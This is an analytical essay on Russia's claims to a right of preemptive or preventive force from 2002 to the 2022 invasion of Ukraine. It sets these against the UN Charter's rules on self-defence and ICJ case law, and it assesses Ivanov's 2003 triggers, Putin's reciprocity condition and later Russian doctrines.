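# Russian claims of a right to preemptive force, from the 2002 counterterrorism statements to Ukraine in 2022

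## The law on using force before an attack

Since 2002 Russian leaders have claimed a right to use military force before an attack on Russia occurs. They claimed it first against terrorist bases in other countries, later against states they described as threatening, and in February 2022 as part of the case for invading Ukraine. Over the same years Russian diplomats condemned American and Israeli first strikes as breaches of international law. Both the claims and the condemnations are based on the *jus ad bellum*, the small body of rules on when a state may resort to force.

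### The ban and its exception

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty that binds nearly every state, forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Before 1945, states largely judged for themselves when war was necessary, as the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan recounts in *Israel’s Rising Lion* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The Charter left them two lawful ways to use force.

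One lawful way to use force before an attack is through the UN Security Council. Articles 39 and 42 of the UN Charter empower the Council to identify a "threat to the peace" and take military action against it, even if no attack has occurred. The decision requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto it.

The other legal basis for using force is self-defence. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

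The usual meaning of "armed attack" comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in its 1986 judgment *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its ports and arming the contras, a rebel force. The judges reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, which excludes frontier incidents. Sending armed bands across a border qualifies if their raid matches a regular army's attack in scale and effects. Giving rebels weapons or supplies does not qualify, though it may be unlawful on other grounds. In *Russia's attack on Ukraine and the jus ad bellum*, Green, Henderson and Ruys (2022) point out that not everyone accepts the gravity threshold, citing the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, and that how grave the force must be remains unsettled.

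The United States answered Nicaragua's case by claiming collective self-defence, the use of force to defend another state that has been attacked. It said it was protecting El Salvador, whose rebels had received arms through Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that the victim itself, not the state helping it, must declare that it has been attacked, and that it must also request help. El Salvador did both only long after the American operations began.

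Two further conditions, necessity and proportionality, come from customary law and do not appear in the text of Article 51. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate only if its scale fits that purpose. In *Nicaragua*, the judges found the American measures unnecessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. They also found the mining of ports and attacks on oil installations far out of proportion to the flow of arms. The judges added that the operations would have been unlawful even if they had met both conditions, because no armed attack had taken place.

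### Three readings of "if an armed attack occurs"

On the strict reading, a state may use force only once an attack has begun, though a missile already on its way is enough. Marja Lehto, an ambassador for legal affairs at Finland's foreign ministry, observes in the Lieber Institute's *The Jus ad Bellum Aspects of the Russian War in Ukraine* (2024) that very few states or scholars would require a government to wait for the impact.

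The imminence reading also allows force against an armed attack that is about to happen, which lawyers often call anticipatory self-defence. They usually describe it in words from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, a small steamer that American sympathisers were using to help rebels in British-ruled Canada, and Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in a series of letters that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

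Scholars have long disputed whether this formula survived the Charter. Hagerty (2023), in *Russia's Legal-Political Argumentation at the Outbreak of Its War Against Ukraine*, sets out the dispute through Ian Brownlie and Oscar Schachter. Brownlie held that any customary right to strike first belonged to the period before 1945 and is incompatible with the words "armed attack" in Article 51. Schachter answered that the drafters had not clearly meant to abolish the older right, and that the law should not treat a state as a lawbreaker for acting when an attack is plainly coming and the danger is great. The word "inherent" in Article 51 supports Schachter, since it suggests a right that existed before the treaty. But Craig Forcese, a historian of the *Caroline* affair whom Hagerty also cites, regards the British raid as a response to an attack that had been going on for weeks, which would make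 it a poor precedent for striking first.

Green and colleagues write that acceptance of self-defence against an imminent attack may well be the majority view, but that many states and lawyers still reject it. Khachatryan, in Völkerrechtsblog, goes further and calls it the governing standard. The ICJ has never decided the question. It expressed no view in *Nicaragua*, and again in 2005, because neither side had raised the issue.

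Even those who accept the imminence reading disagree about what "imminent" means. Khachatryan distinguishes two tests. Under the first, an attack is imminent when preparations for it have reached an advanced and visible stage. Under the second, it is imminent once the enemy has the capability to attack and has irrevocably decided to use it at some future point. Supporters of the second test often add that the defender must be facing its last chance to act. Because this test can cover an attack that is still some way off, it depends heavily on proof of the decision. Lehto, writing for the Lieber Institute, cites the lawyer Marko Milanović's concern that in an autocracy the decision may rest with one man, who can change his mind at the last moment.

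Lehto's example of the risk is Georgia in August 2008. President Saakashvili learned late one evening that Russian military vehicles were coming through the only tunnel into the country, and he ordered an operation. Lehto writes that the operation could in principle have met the criteria for anticipatory self-defence. Georgia still received much of the blame for the war.

The preventive reading drops the requirement of imminence. It allows force against a threat that may mature later, on the ground that waiting would make the threat worse or impossible to stop. To see how far the readings differ, suppose a government fears that its neighbour will fire missiles at its main naval port.

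| How near the attack is | Strict reading | Imminence reading | Preventive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missiles are in the air | Force allowed | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| Crews are fuelling the missiles, with orders to fire within hours | Not yet | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| The neighbour is building a missile factory that will open in three years | No | No | Force allowed |

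In all three cases, any use of force must be necessary and proportionate. Destroying the launchers in the second case might meet both requirements, but occupying the neighbour's capital almost certainly would not. The test of irrevocable decision could also change the answer about the factory if the government could prove that its neighbour had already decided to fire the first missiles the factory produced and that there would be no later chance to stop them. Without such proof, the government can take the matter to the Security Council, whose powers cover all three cases.

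### The 2002 American strategy and the Court on "preventative" needs

The best-known assertion of the preventive reading is in the National Security Strategy that President George W. Bush issued in September 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September. The administration argued that the old idea of imminence, which lawyers tied to visible mobilisation, no longer suited the threat from enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The United States would therefore act even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. In Iraq's case, Khachatryan explains in Völkerrechtsblog, the fear was that Baghdad might pass such weapons to terrorists. The argument has some force, because waiting for proof is less attractive when the possible attack is more destructive.

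Most lawyers nevertheless rejected the doctrine. Green and colleagues say it was "wholly baseless" in both 2002 and 2022. Their main reason comes from Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, who later explained why Washington had chosen not to plead self-defence. Chayes wrote that if a state may use force against whatever it judges to be a future danger, the decision becomes purely national, and outsiders have no standard by which to review it or even criticise it intelligently. Under the imminence reading, outsiders can check evidence such as fuel, orders and troop movements, but they have much less to check when a state forecasts another's intentions several years ahead.

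The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing the use of force before an attack in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda over a large military intervention that began in 1998. Uganda's high command had set out five aims for the operation, including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory, keeping a political vacuum from harming Uganda, and being in a position to guard against "irresponsible threats of invasion". In paragraph 143, the judges noted that only one of the five aims referred to anything that had already happened, and they described the security needs behind the list as "essentially preventative".

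Green and colleagues cite this paragraph as confirmation that preventive needs cannot sustain a claim of self-defence. On its own, it falls short of confirmation, because Uganda had told the Court that it was responding to past attacks, so nobody had argued for a preventive right, and the judges presented their remark as an observation. Other passages of the same judgment give stronger support. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) and the judgment itself both describe Uganda's aims as "not consonant with the concept of self-defence". In paragraph 148, the Court adds that Article 51 does not let a state use force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits, which is hard to reconcile with a preventive right.

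### Armed groups on foreign soil

Russia's first claims, in 2002, concerned terrorists. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack, but *Nicaragua* dealt with armed bands that a state had sent or had a substantial part in sending. Some groups, however, attack from the territory of a government that did not send them. Under the "unable or unwilling" argument, a state may strike an armed group on foreign soil if the government there cannot or will not stop it. The striking state does not have to accuse the host government of an attack, only of failing to prevent one. The argument addresses only where a state may strike, so a government that relies on it still has to show that the group has attacked or, on the imminence reading, is about to.

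States and lawyers remain divided over the argument, and the International Court of Justice left it undecided in Congo's case against Uganda. Rebels of the Allied Democratic Forces had raided Uganda from eastern Congo, and Uganda's commanders had recorded that successive Congolese governments lacked effective control of all their territory, which is close to calling those governments "unable". The court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the raids, so it saw no need to rule on whether international law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. It did remark that seizing airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border seemed out of proportion to the raids. *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* held that the right of self-defence does not depend on an attack by a state. It accepted that Uganda could defend itself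 against the irregulars, but found that Uganda's operations stopped being necessary and proportionate after 1 September 1998.

### How a claim can confirm or change the rule

The ban on force exists in customary law as well as in the Charter. Custom forms from what states generally do and their belief that the law requires it. Any official justification for using force can therefore affect the law beyond the dispute in which a government offers it, and the International Court of Justice explained this effect in *Nicaragua*.

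In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule can survive without perfect compliance (para. 186). If a government breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, that defence confirms the rule, whether or not the facts support it. A state's reliance on a new right or an unprecedented exception may change the law, but only "if shared in principle by other States" (para. 207). The Court was writing there about intervention in another country's affairs, not about force as such, though its reasoning rests on how custom forms in general. American officials had at times justified interventions by pointing to a country's ideology or its level of armaments, and the Court treated these as statements of policy that asserted no legal rule. By the same logic, a general's threat at a press conference is weaker evidence of a legal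 claim than a letter to the Security Council that invokes Article 51.

Lehto, writing for the Lieber Institute, regards the 2002 US strategy as a failed attempt to change the law, since the 2005 UN World Summit concluded that the Charter's existing provisions on force were sufficient. The United States had not fully tested the doctrine in law either, because its formal case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on earlier Security Council resolutions. Lehto also holds that even an implausible plea of self-defence reaffirms the rule, because the dispute is then about facts. That is persuasive when a government wrongly claims that an attack was imminent, but less so when it pleads self-defence against a danger that it does not itself describe as imminent. The government is then widening the exception while still calling it self-defence, and whether the law changes depends on how other states respond.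 Khachatryan, in Völkerrechtsblog, worries about that response. After Israel struck Iran in June 2025, the United States, Australia, Germany and France explicitly or implicitly supported its "self-defence" without making the legal basis clear.

### The words

Much of the confusion in this field comes from inconsistent terms. Hagerty uses "preemptive" for action against an imminent attack and "preventive" for action against a more distant one. Green and colleagues call the second kind "pre-emptive self-defence", and they warn that scholars use these terms in different ways. Officials use them even more loosely. In their speeches, "preemptive force" can mean any force used by a state before an attack has landed. It is clearer to reserve "anticipatory self-defence" for force against an imminent armed attack and "preventive force" for force against a threat that is not imminent.

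Russian has a similar pair of adjectives. *Preventivny* is a borrowed word that resembles the English "preventive". *Uprezhdayushchy* comes from a verb meaning to forestall, so it is closer to "preemptive". Russian speakers do not distinguish the two as lawyers writing in English try to, and a *preventivny udar* (strike) may be a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. Translators also render either word as "preemptive" or "preventive". An English transcript in which a Russian minister promises "preventive strikes" is therefore poor evidence that he had a distant threat in mind. His description of the threat, including how soon he expected it, is better evidence.

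## Force against states: the 2003 defence paper and its reciprocity condition

In September 2002 President Vladimir Putin accused Georgia of failing to control fighters from Chechnya, a separatist region of southern Russia, who were sheltering on Georgian territory. He threatened to strike them if the Georgian government did not stop them. The claim widened in October 2003. A Defence Ministry paper, followed by two weeks of statements from Putin and his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, left open the use of force before an attack wherever Russia's interests required it, possibly against another government as well as armed groups.

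### The Defence Ministry paper of 2 October 2003

The ministry released the 73-page paper for a meeting of Putin, Ivanov and Russia's top commanders. Its title translates roughly as "The Priority Tasks of the Development of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation". Much of the paper dealt with military reform. Trifonov (2003), in *'Ivanov Doctrine' Reflects Moscow's Growing Confidence in the CIS and Beyond*, describes plans for lighter infantry, more special forces and long-range precision missiles.

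Ivanov told the commanders that Russia could not absolutely rule out the preventive use of force "if Russia's interests or its obligations as an ally require it". The Russian news agency ITAR-TASS reported the remark, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Mulls Altered Nuclear Doctrine*. Obligations to allies provide some legal basis for force. Russia's main allies were the members of the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a group of former Soviet states, and Russia could lawfully defend one of them if it had suffered an armed attack and asked for help. But Article 51 does not permit force to protect a state's "interests", which almost any foreign policy dispute affects.

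An article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs sets out the paper's main ideas and repeats Ivanov's formula almost word for word. It lists foreign interference in Russia's internal affairs and instability in neighbouring countries with weak governments among the new external threats. It also concedes that no conflict outside Russia then posed a direct military threat to the country. Ivanov was therefore not responding to an attack in preparation, and his wording did not make one a condition for using force. The article describes the use of armed force "by the decision of individual states" as "a very dangerous trend", so the paper's supporters were condemning unilateral force while reserving it for Russia.

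Both the new claim and the older one about terrorists relied on the weakness of neighbouring governments. Putin had argued that Georgia's government was too weak to stop armed groups on its territory, but in the 2003 paper weakness could count as a threat even where no armed group had attacked anyone. According to Trifonov, the ministry planned to meet such threats with pre-emptive missile strikes and special operations. Jakulevičius and Bučiūnas, in *The Review of the Russian Military Policy*, concluded that Moscow now defined its interests and threats so broadly that it could always find a formal pretext for using force in another state. Both men worked for Lithuania's defence ministry and had reason to expect the worst of Moscow, but the word "interests" is open-ended enough to allow their reading.

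The paper was not a military doctrine, although journalists soon called it the "Ivanov doctrine". The Arms Control Association pointed out that a change of doctrine needed Putin's signature. The paper also lacked a doctrine's form and level of approval. De Haas, in *Putin's Security Policy in the Past, Present and Future*, treats it as a defence white paper. The doctrine Putin had signed in April 2000 remained in force until February 2010. Moscow called that doctrine "defensive in nature", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine*.

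Press reports blurred this distinction. Dawn's *Moscow has right to stage pre-emptive strikes* claimed that Ivanov's comments "only confirmed" the existing doctrine. That is hard to reconcile with de Haas's summary of the 2000 documents, under which Russia would use all its forces if necessary to repel armed aggression once other means had failed. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Warns of Preemptive Strikes* reported that the Kremlin had updated its "military protocol" to allow preventive strikes. The only changes by then were a ministry paper and the public position of two senior officials.

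### Ivanov's triggers

Ivanov gave more detail a few days later in Reykjavik. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported that he would allow preventive force when a threat was growing and was "visible, clear, and unavoidable". He would also allow it in response to instability in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association of most former Soviet republics, or a direct threat to Russian citizens there, and in response to an attempt to cut Russia off from regions essential to its survival or important to it economically or financially. The table pairs these triggers, and the allied obligations he had mentioned in Moscow, with the nearest argument in international law.

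| Ivanov's ground for force | Nearest legal argument | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation to an ally | Collective self-defence | The ally must face an armed attack and request help |
| A "visible, clear, and unavoidable" threat | Anticipatory self-defence | Ivanov did not require the attack to be close |
| Danger to Russian citizens in the CIS | Rescue of nationals abroad, which many states do not accept | Ivanov later included "compatriots" and their civil rights |
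| Lost access to economically vital regions | None | Losing access is not an armed attack |

Ivanov's "visible, clear, and unavoidable" threat comes nearest to the accepted law. Another English report, in the CACI Analyst (2003), gives the words as "distinct, clear, and inevitable". Both versions describe how certain the threat is but not how soon it will arrive, and an inevitable attack can still be years away. Ivanov's test therefore resembles the irrevocable-decision test of imminence and raises the same problem of proof. But if Russia could show that troops were visibly preparing to cross its border, his words would also fit the ordinary reading of imminence.

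Some governments have sent troops to rescue their citizens abroad and called this self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether such rescues are legal, but the argument covers at most a limited rescue of people whose lives are in danger. Ivanov went well beyond it at a NATO meeting in Colorado Springs on 9 October, when he spoke of "dozens of millions" of ethnic Russians and Russian nationals in the CIS and named their civil and human rights as well as their lives. Many of these people were citizens of the states where they lived.

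A change of wording in the 2000 doctrine led De Haas to suggest that the General Staff might have become less willing to fight for Russian minorities abroad. Earlier doctrines had listed threats to Russians *za rubezhom*, a phrase that suggests nearby and familiar countries, while the 2000 text used a neutral word for "foreign". One changed word is thin evidence, and Ivanov's remarks in 2003 suggest otherwise.

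The economic trigger has the least support in law. The International Court of Justice rejected it in substance two years later, in its remarks on "perceived security interests" in Congo's case against Uganda. Ivanov's ministry reasoned, according to the article in Russia in Global Affairs, that states had once used force against direct threats to their security but were increasingly using it to defend economic interests, which "objectively" widened the field for military action. This describes how states behave but gives no reason to think the behaviour lawful. The article also gives the armed forces the task of furthering Russia's economic and political interests, which could include operations ordered by the president.

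Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, responded to the triggers by saying that "Russia means Georgia when it talks about preemptive strikes," according to RFE/RL. Nikolai Zlobin, an analyst in Washington, agreed that Ivanov might have had Georgia in mind. Zlobin did not formally count as preventive some strikes attributed to Russia in 2002 in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, where Chechen fighters had sheltered, because Russian officials had presented them as the destruction of terrorist groups and not as an attempt to change Georgian policy. The 2003 triggers went further, since under them Georgian policy could itself have been the reason for an attack.

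When a Georgian journalist in Colorado Springs asked whether Russia would strike Georgia over Chechen fighters, Ivanov did not answer directly. He said all Russia needed from Georgia was for no threats to come from its territory.

### The nuclear denial

Reports of the ministry's paper had alarmed NATO governments, partly because of a warning that Russia would change its nuclear strategy if the alliance kept an "offensive" military doctrine. In *Press briefing*, which NATO published in an interpreter's English version, Ivanov (2003) denied that the paper provided for preventive nuclear strikes and said nuclear weapons were still a means of political deterrence. When a journalist asked whether this differed from American policy, which could include pre-emptive nuclear use, he agreed that it did. According to China Daily's *Russia soothes NATO concerns over nuclear posture* (2003), the American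 envoy to NATO, Nicholas Burns, told reporters that Ivanov had dismissed the press accounts as erroneous.

RFE/RL quotes Ivanov as promising that Russia would "under no circumstances" be the first to strike with nuclear weapons. But the 2000 doctrine reserved the right to answer a large conventional attack with nuclear weapons in situations critical to Russia's security, which would mean using them first. The promise is consistent with the doctrine only if Ivanov meant that Russia would not launch a nuclear strike before it was attacked.

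Ivanov maintained Russia's claim to the preventive use of conventional force. He said Russia did "not welcome" the practice, but that it existed in the world and Russia would not give it up voluntarily. He added that political, diplomatic and economic means would have to be exhausted first. This condition resembles the legal requirement of necessity, but it does not replace the requirement of an armed attack, since a government can run out of diplomatic options in a dispute over energy or minority rights without anyone having attacked it.

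The claim was selective. When a reporter at the same briefing asked about boarding ships at sea to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, Ivanov preferred agreed action under international law and within the United Nations, and did not mention a right to act alone.

### Putin's reciprocity condition

Putin instead based the claim on other states' conduct. On 9 October, the day of Ivanov's briefing, he said in Yekaterinburg that Russia kept the right to strike first if the practice "continues to be used around the world", RFE/RL reported. He repeated the condition in an Al Jazeera interview, which Iran Watch's *President Putin Interview with Al Jazeera (Excerpts)* (2003) dates to 16 October. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the fullest English version, via Interfax and AFP. "We are against such a policy," Putin said, but if other nations continued to give it priority in their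 foreign policy, Russia "reserves the right to act in the same way".

Putin presented this as what Ivanov had meant all along, but the record only partly supports him. In his statement to the commanders and his list in Reykjavik, Ivanov based the right on dangers to Russia and, as reported, did not make it depend on how other states behaved. His answer in Colorado Springs came closer to Putin's position because it cited the practice of others. But Ivanov treated that practice as an established fact, while Putin left open the possibility that it would stop.

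Putin's two versions of the condition also differ. In Yekaterinburg he spoke of a practice in use, which suggests actual strikes. On Al Jazeera he spoke of states that made preventive strikes a priority in their policy. A published strategy, such as the American one of 2002, could meet that condition even if no strike took place. He did not say which states counted, how many strikes would amount to a practice, or who would decide that it had ended.

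### A legal right, retaliation or a bargain

If Putin was claiming a legal right, it cannot have been the ordinary right of self-defence, because every state holds that right whatever Washington does. The condition makes more sense as a remark about customary law. If other states' practice changed the rule, Russia would have the same freedom as everyone else.

This reading has a drawback for Moscow, because a customary right would belong to Russia's rivals too. If Russia could strike Georgia over a threat that might take several years to develop, Georgia could strike Russia on the same grounds. The reading is also hard to reconcile with Putin's statement that Russia was against the policy, since a government that objects to a new rule helps keep it from forming.

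A simpler explanation is that Russia was retaliating: the United States had broken the rules, so Russia felt free to break them too. The law of state responsibility lets a wronged state respond with countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations. But under the 2001 articles of the UN's International Law Commission, countermeasures may target only the wrongdoer and may not involve force. An American attack on Iraq could not entitle Russia to attack Georgia, which had not wronged Russia through that attack. A government that relies on retaliation also accepts that preventive force is wrong, so it cannot later defend its own preventive strike as lawful.

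Putin may instead have been bargaining, threatening to adopt the practice to make others give it up. The wording fits this explanation best. He opposed the policy and named a condition that others could meet, and Ivanov's refusal to renounce it "on a voluntary basis" sounds as if he was saving that concession for a negotiation. Similarly, the ministry's paper warned that Russia might have to revise its doctrine if the United States kept supporting pre-emptive action and moved further towards low-yield nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

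Read as a bargain, the condition would commit Russia to drop its claim if the Americans dropped theirs. Russian diplomats could also condemn each new American strike while reserving the right to preemptive force, since both belong to the same position. But a threat of unlawful force is itself unlawful under Article 2(4). Putin's general warning named no target and was probably too vague to count as such a threat, but a similar warning addressed to Georgia might have counted.

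The bargain was also weak in practice, because the likely victims of Russian preventive strikes were Russia's small neighbours and the United States would lose little by refusing. Russia's ability to carry out the threat was in doubt too. Trifonov noted that the army was bogged down in Chechnya, that most of the ageing strategic bombers were not ready for combat, and that the air force had few aircraft able to guide precision weapons. He expected Russian policy towards its neighbours to change little in the short term.

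Al Jazeera also asked Putin about possible targets. He replied that he was not very interested in who they might be, and that anyone who threatened Russia should know that "the response will be adequate", as the CACI Analyst (2003) reported. In Russian political speech "adequate" usually means proportionate. Promising a proportionate response to a threat is deterrent language, and it leaves unclear whether Russia would wait to be attacked before using force. Neither Putin nor Ivanov invoked Article 51 in any of these reported remarks. The reciprocity condition is therefore weak evidence that Russia was asserting a new legal rule, under the distinction in *Nicaragua* between statements of policy and legal claims.

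### Talk for a domestic audience

Some Russian analysts thought observers abroad were taking the statements too seriously. Pavel Felgenhauer, a military analyst in Moscow, told RFE/RL that they were "for domestic consumption". He thought Russian politicians talked tough at home and turned conciliatory abroad, as Ivanov had done over nuclear weapons in Colorado Springs.

The day after the commanders' meeting, RFE/RL (2003) quoted Aleksandr Pikaev, an arms control expert at a Moscow research institute, who suggested an electoral motive. Parliamentary elections were due that December and a presidential election the following March, and the ruling party needed the votes of soldiers, their families and defence workers, who together numbered in the millions. The government had also asked for about two billion dollars more for the military. Pikaev also pointed to NATO's expansion towards Russia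 and Moscow's failure to get the security guarantees it wanted.

The election theory explains the timing and the boasting about missiles better than it explains the claim. Ivanov repeated the conventional claim to NATO's defence ministers and the foreign press, and Putin did so on an Arab television channel. Jakulevičius and Bučiūnas record that, at a meeting with NATO in Romania in October 2004, after both elections, Ivanov stressed the possibility of preventive strikes. He would have had little reason to do so if the claim had been meant only for Russian voters.

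Internal disagreement may explain some of the paper's inconsistency. De Haas and Trifonov both concluded from its contradictions that it had several authors. Trifonov thought it offered "something for everyone", with threats for conservatives and a modern army for liberals, and that the ambiguity left Putin free to change direction.

### What Russia adopted

Later laws and doctrines adopted parts of Ivanov's list but left out the most expansive ones. The first was an amendment to the Law on Defence, which President Dmitry Medvedev signed in November 2009, after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. It allowed Russian forces to operate abroad to repel an attack on Russian troops stationed there, to protect Russian citizens from armed attack, and to fight piracy. They could also repel *or prevent* an armed attack on another state that had asked Russia for help.

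The word "prevent" allows action before an attack has landed. The amendment tied it to an armed attack and a request, so it is compatible with collective self-defence against an imminent attack, at least for those who accept that self-defence extends to imminent attacks. The text does not say how close the attack must be. The amendment thus put into law narrower versions of Ivanov's allied obligations and his concern for Russian citizens, the latter now limited to armed attacks on them. It did not mention lost economic access.

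A new military doctrine followed three months later, after repeated delays and a political struggle over its contents. In October 2009 the secretary of Russia's Security Council, Nikolai Patrushev, had told the newspaper *Izvestia* that it would allow for a preventive nuclear strike on an aggressor in critical situations. The doctrine Medvedev published contained no such provision. He approved it on 5 February 2010 by the decree *О Военной доктрине Российской Федерации* (President of the Russian Federation, 2010), which also repealed the decree approving the 2000 doctrine.

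Putin replaced the earlier doctrine in December 2014 with a new *Военная доктрина Российской Федерации* (President of the Russian Federation, 2014), which defines a military doctrine as the state's officially adopted views on armed defence. The two doctrines are nearly identical on the use of force. Both treat force as lawful when used to repel aggression against Russia or its allies, to keep or restore peace by decision of the Security Council or another collective security body, and to protect Russian citizens abroad in line with international law. Neither contains Ivanov's preventive formula or Putin's reciprocity condition.

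The condition of last resort lasted longer. In the English text on the Cyber Policy Portal, *The Russian Federation's National Security Strategy* (President of the Russian Federation, 2015) permitted military force to protect national interests only after non-violent measures had been tried. This condition is similar to Ivanov's promise in Colorado Springs. The strategy also kept "national interests" as a possible reason for force, which is broader than self-defence, although it committed Russia to the principles of international law. A new strategy replaced it in 2021.

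The most relevant text is the Foreign Policy Concept that Putin approved in March 2023, thirteen months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It describes Article 51 as an adequate legal basis for self-defence that needs no revision. It then lists tasks for the armed forces, among them "repelling and preventing" an armed attack on Russia or its allies. Prevention now covered Russia itself as well as a state that had asked for help. Because the passage still refers to an armed attack, a Russian lawyer could defend it as anticipatory self-defence. A lawyer could also use it to justify preventive force, since it does not require the attack to be imminent. But Moscow would then have to explain how a right to strike at distant threats fits an article that it says needs no change.

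### What officials said

Officials used much stronger language outside these documents. In March 2019 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, described to Russia's Academy of Military Sciences a "strategy of active defence" that involved measures to neutralise threats to the state pre-emptively. He urged the armed forces to act quickly, forestall the enemy with preventive measures, find its weak points and threaten it with unacceptable damage.

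Gerasimov used forms of both Russian adjectives, *uprezhdayushchy* and *preventivny*, in the same argument, which confirms that little can be inferred about timing from the choice of word. His measures could include a first strike, but also moving troops, exposing an enemy's plans or making a threat. He also noted that Russia's military doctrine was defensive. The speech is good evidence of how the General Staff wanted to fight, but it contains no legal argument about when Russia may start fighting.

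Putin revived the reciprocity condition in December 2022, speaking to reporters in Bishkek. He contrasted Russia's policy of launching its missiles on warning of an incoming attack with American ideas about a preventive, disarming strike, meant to destroy an enemy's command systems before the enemy can use them. He suggested that Russia should perhaps think about adopting the Americans' approach to their own security, and added that Russia was only thinking about it.

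In Bishkek, as in 2003, Putin presented preventive force as an American practice that Russia might copy. The stakes were higher because he was talking about a strike against the forces of a nuclear power, the subject on which Ivanov had once reassured NATO. He only raised the possibility of using preventive force, whereas in 2003 he had reserved the right to use it. The Foreign Policy Concept he approved less than four months later did not mention a disarming strike.

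Medvedev, by then deputy chairman of the Security Council, was blunter in an interview with the state news agency TASS in July 2025. He described the West's support for Ukraine as in essence a full-scale war against Russia and called for a full response, including preventive strikes if necessary. In the same interview he dismissed the idea that Russia planned to attack NATO. If the West was already at war with Russia, as he claimed, a strike would be part of that war rather than preventive; otherwise, he was calling for force against states that had not attacked. His office gives him no power to order such a strike, and neither the amendment nor the doctrine he signed as president makes arming another country a ground for one.

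## Putin's case for invading Ukraine in 2022

Russia attacked Ukraine on several fronts on 24 February 2022. Putin explained his decision in a televised address early that morning. The same day, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vassily Nebenzia, sent the text to the Secretary-General as formal notice under Article 51 of measures taken in self-defence. Neither Putin nor Ivanov had mentioned Article 51 in their reported remarks of 2003. Green and colleagues describe the 2022 attack as the largest military offensive in Europe since the Second World War.

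### A speech as a legal notice

Russia's notice is its *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), UN document S/2022/154. Nebenzia's covering letter contains no argument of its own. Russia's legal case is in the attached speech, which Putin addressed to Russian television viewers and which also covers the collapse of the Soviet Union, traditional values and the Second World War. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at Reading and West Point, accepts in the Lieber Institute's *Russia’s “Special Military Operation” and the (Claimed) Right of Self-Defense* that the letter met the duty to report to the Security Council. But reporting is only a formality, and Russia still had to show that it was acting against an armed attack.

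On 7 March, the Russian Federation (2022) submitted the Kremlin's English translation of the address to the International Court of Justice as an attachment to a letter, so the English wording is the Russian government's own.

*Address by the President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2022), a longer speech that Putin gave on 21 February, contains most of the military detail behind his claims. In it he recognised the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which Russian-backed separatists had proclaimed in eastern Ukraine's Donbas region in 2014. Nebenzia did not enclose this speech, but Putin referred back to it on 24 February.

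### Who was supposed to attack, and when

Putin cited several threats without saying which of them gave Russia the right to use force. Green and colleagues find three claims of individual self-defence in the address, concerning NATO, Ukraine and the safety of Russian citizens in Ukraine, and a claim of collective self-defence on behalf of the two republics.

| Alleged threat | What Putin described | When the harm would come | Nearest legal claim |
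|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Alliance forces and missiles reaching Russia's border through Ukraine | Over "decades to come or maybe forever" | Preventive force |
| Ukraine | Nationalists preparing to attack Crimea and seeking nuclear weapons | "Only a matter of time" | Mostly preventive, with hints of imminence |
| Danger to Russian citizens | "Bloody crimes" against civilians in Ukraine | Already committed | Protection of nationals abroad |
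| Attacks on Donetsk and Luhansk | Eight years of "genocide" | Under way | Collective self-defence |

Putin's statements about NATO amount to an argument for preventive force. He warned that a military presence next to Russia, "if we permit it to go ahead", would create "an ever mounting and totally unacceptable threat". He was describing a threat that would grow over decades rather than an imminent attack, and by saying "if" he conceded that the presence he feared was not yet in place.

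Putin had been even plainer three days earlier. Some European governments had told Moscow not to worry, because Ukraine would not join NATO overnight. He answered that if it did not happen tomorrow, it would happen the day after, and that from "the historical perspective" this changed nothing. Timing is central to the law of self-defence, however, because a claim of preemptive self-defence depends on whether an attack is imminent.

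In the same speech, Putin based part of his case for striking first on a fear that the United States might one day strike Russia first. If the United States placed missiles in Ukraine, he said, Tomahawk cruise missiles would reach Moscow in under 35 minutes, ballistic missiles from Kharkiv in seven or eight, and hypersonic weapons in four or five. He compared this to "a knife to the throat". He also claimed that American planning documents allowed for a preemptive strike on an enemy's missile systems, and that Ukraine would serve as the forward base for such a strike on Russia.

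Putin came closer to alleging an imminent attack when he turned to Ukraine. He said that a "showdown" with Ukrainian nationalists was unavoidable and that they were "getting ready and waiting for the right moment". Soon afterwards he said that Russia's opponents had not left it "any other option" than to use force. Green and colleagues take this last phrase as a sign that he saw the Ukrainian threat as more imminent than NATO's, but it is weak evidence for that. It follows a list of earlier Russian operations in the Caucasus, Crimea and Syria, which Putin said had also been forced on Russia. He was claiming that force was necessary, which a government can believe long before an attack is close. The remark about waiting for the right moment is better evidence, but he gave no date, plan or troop movement to support it.

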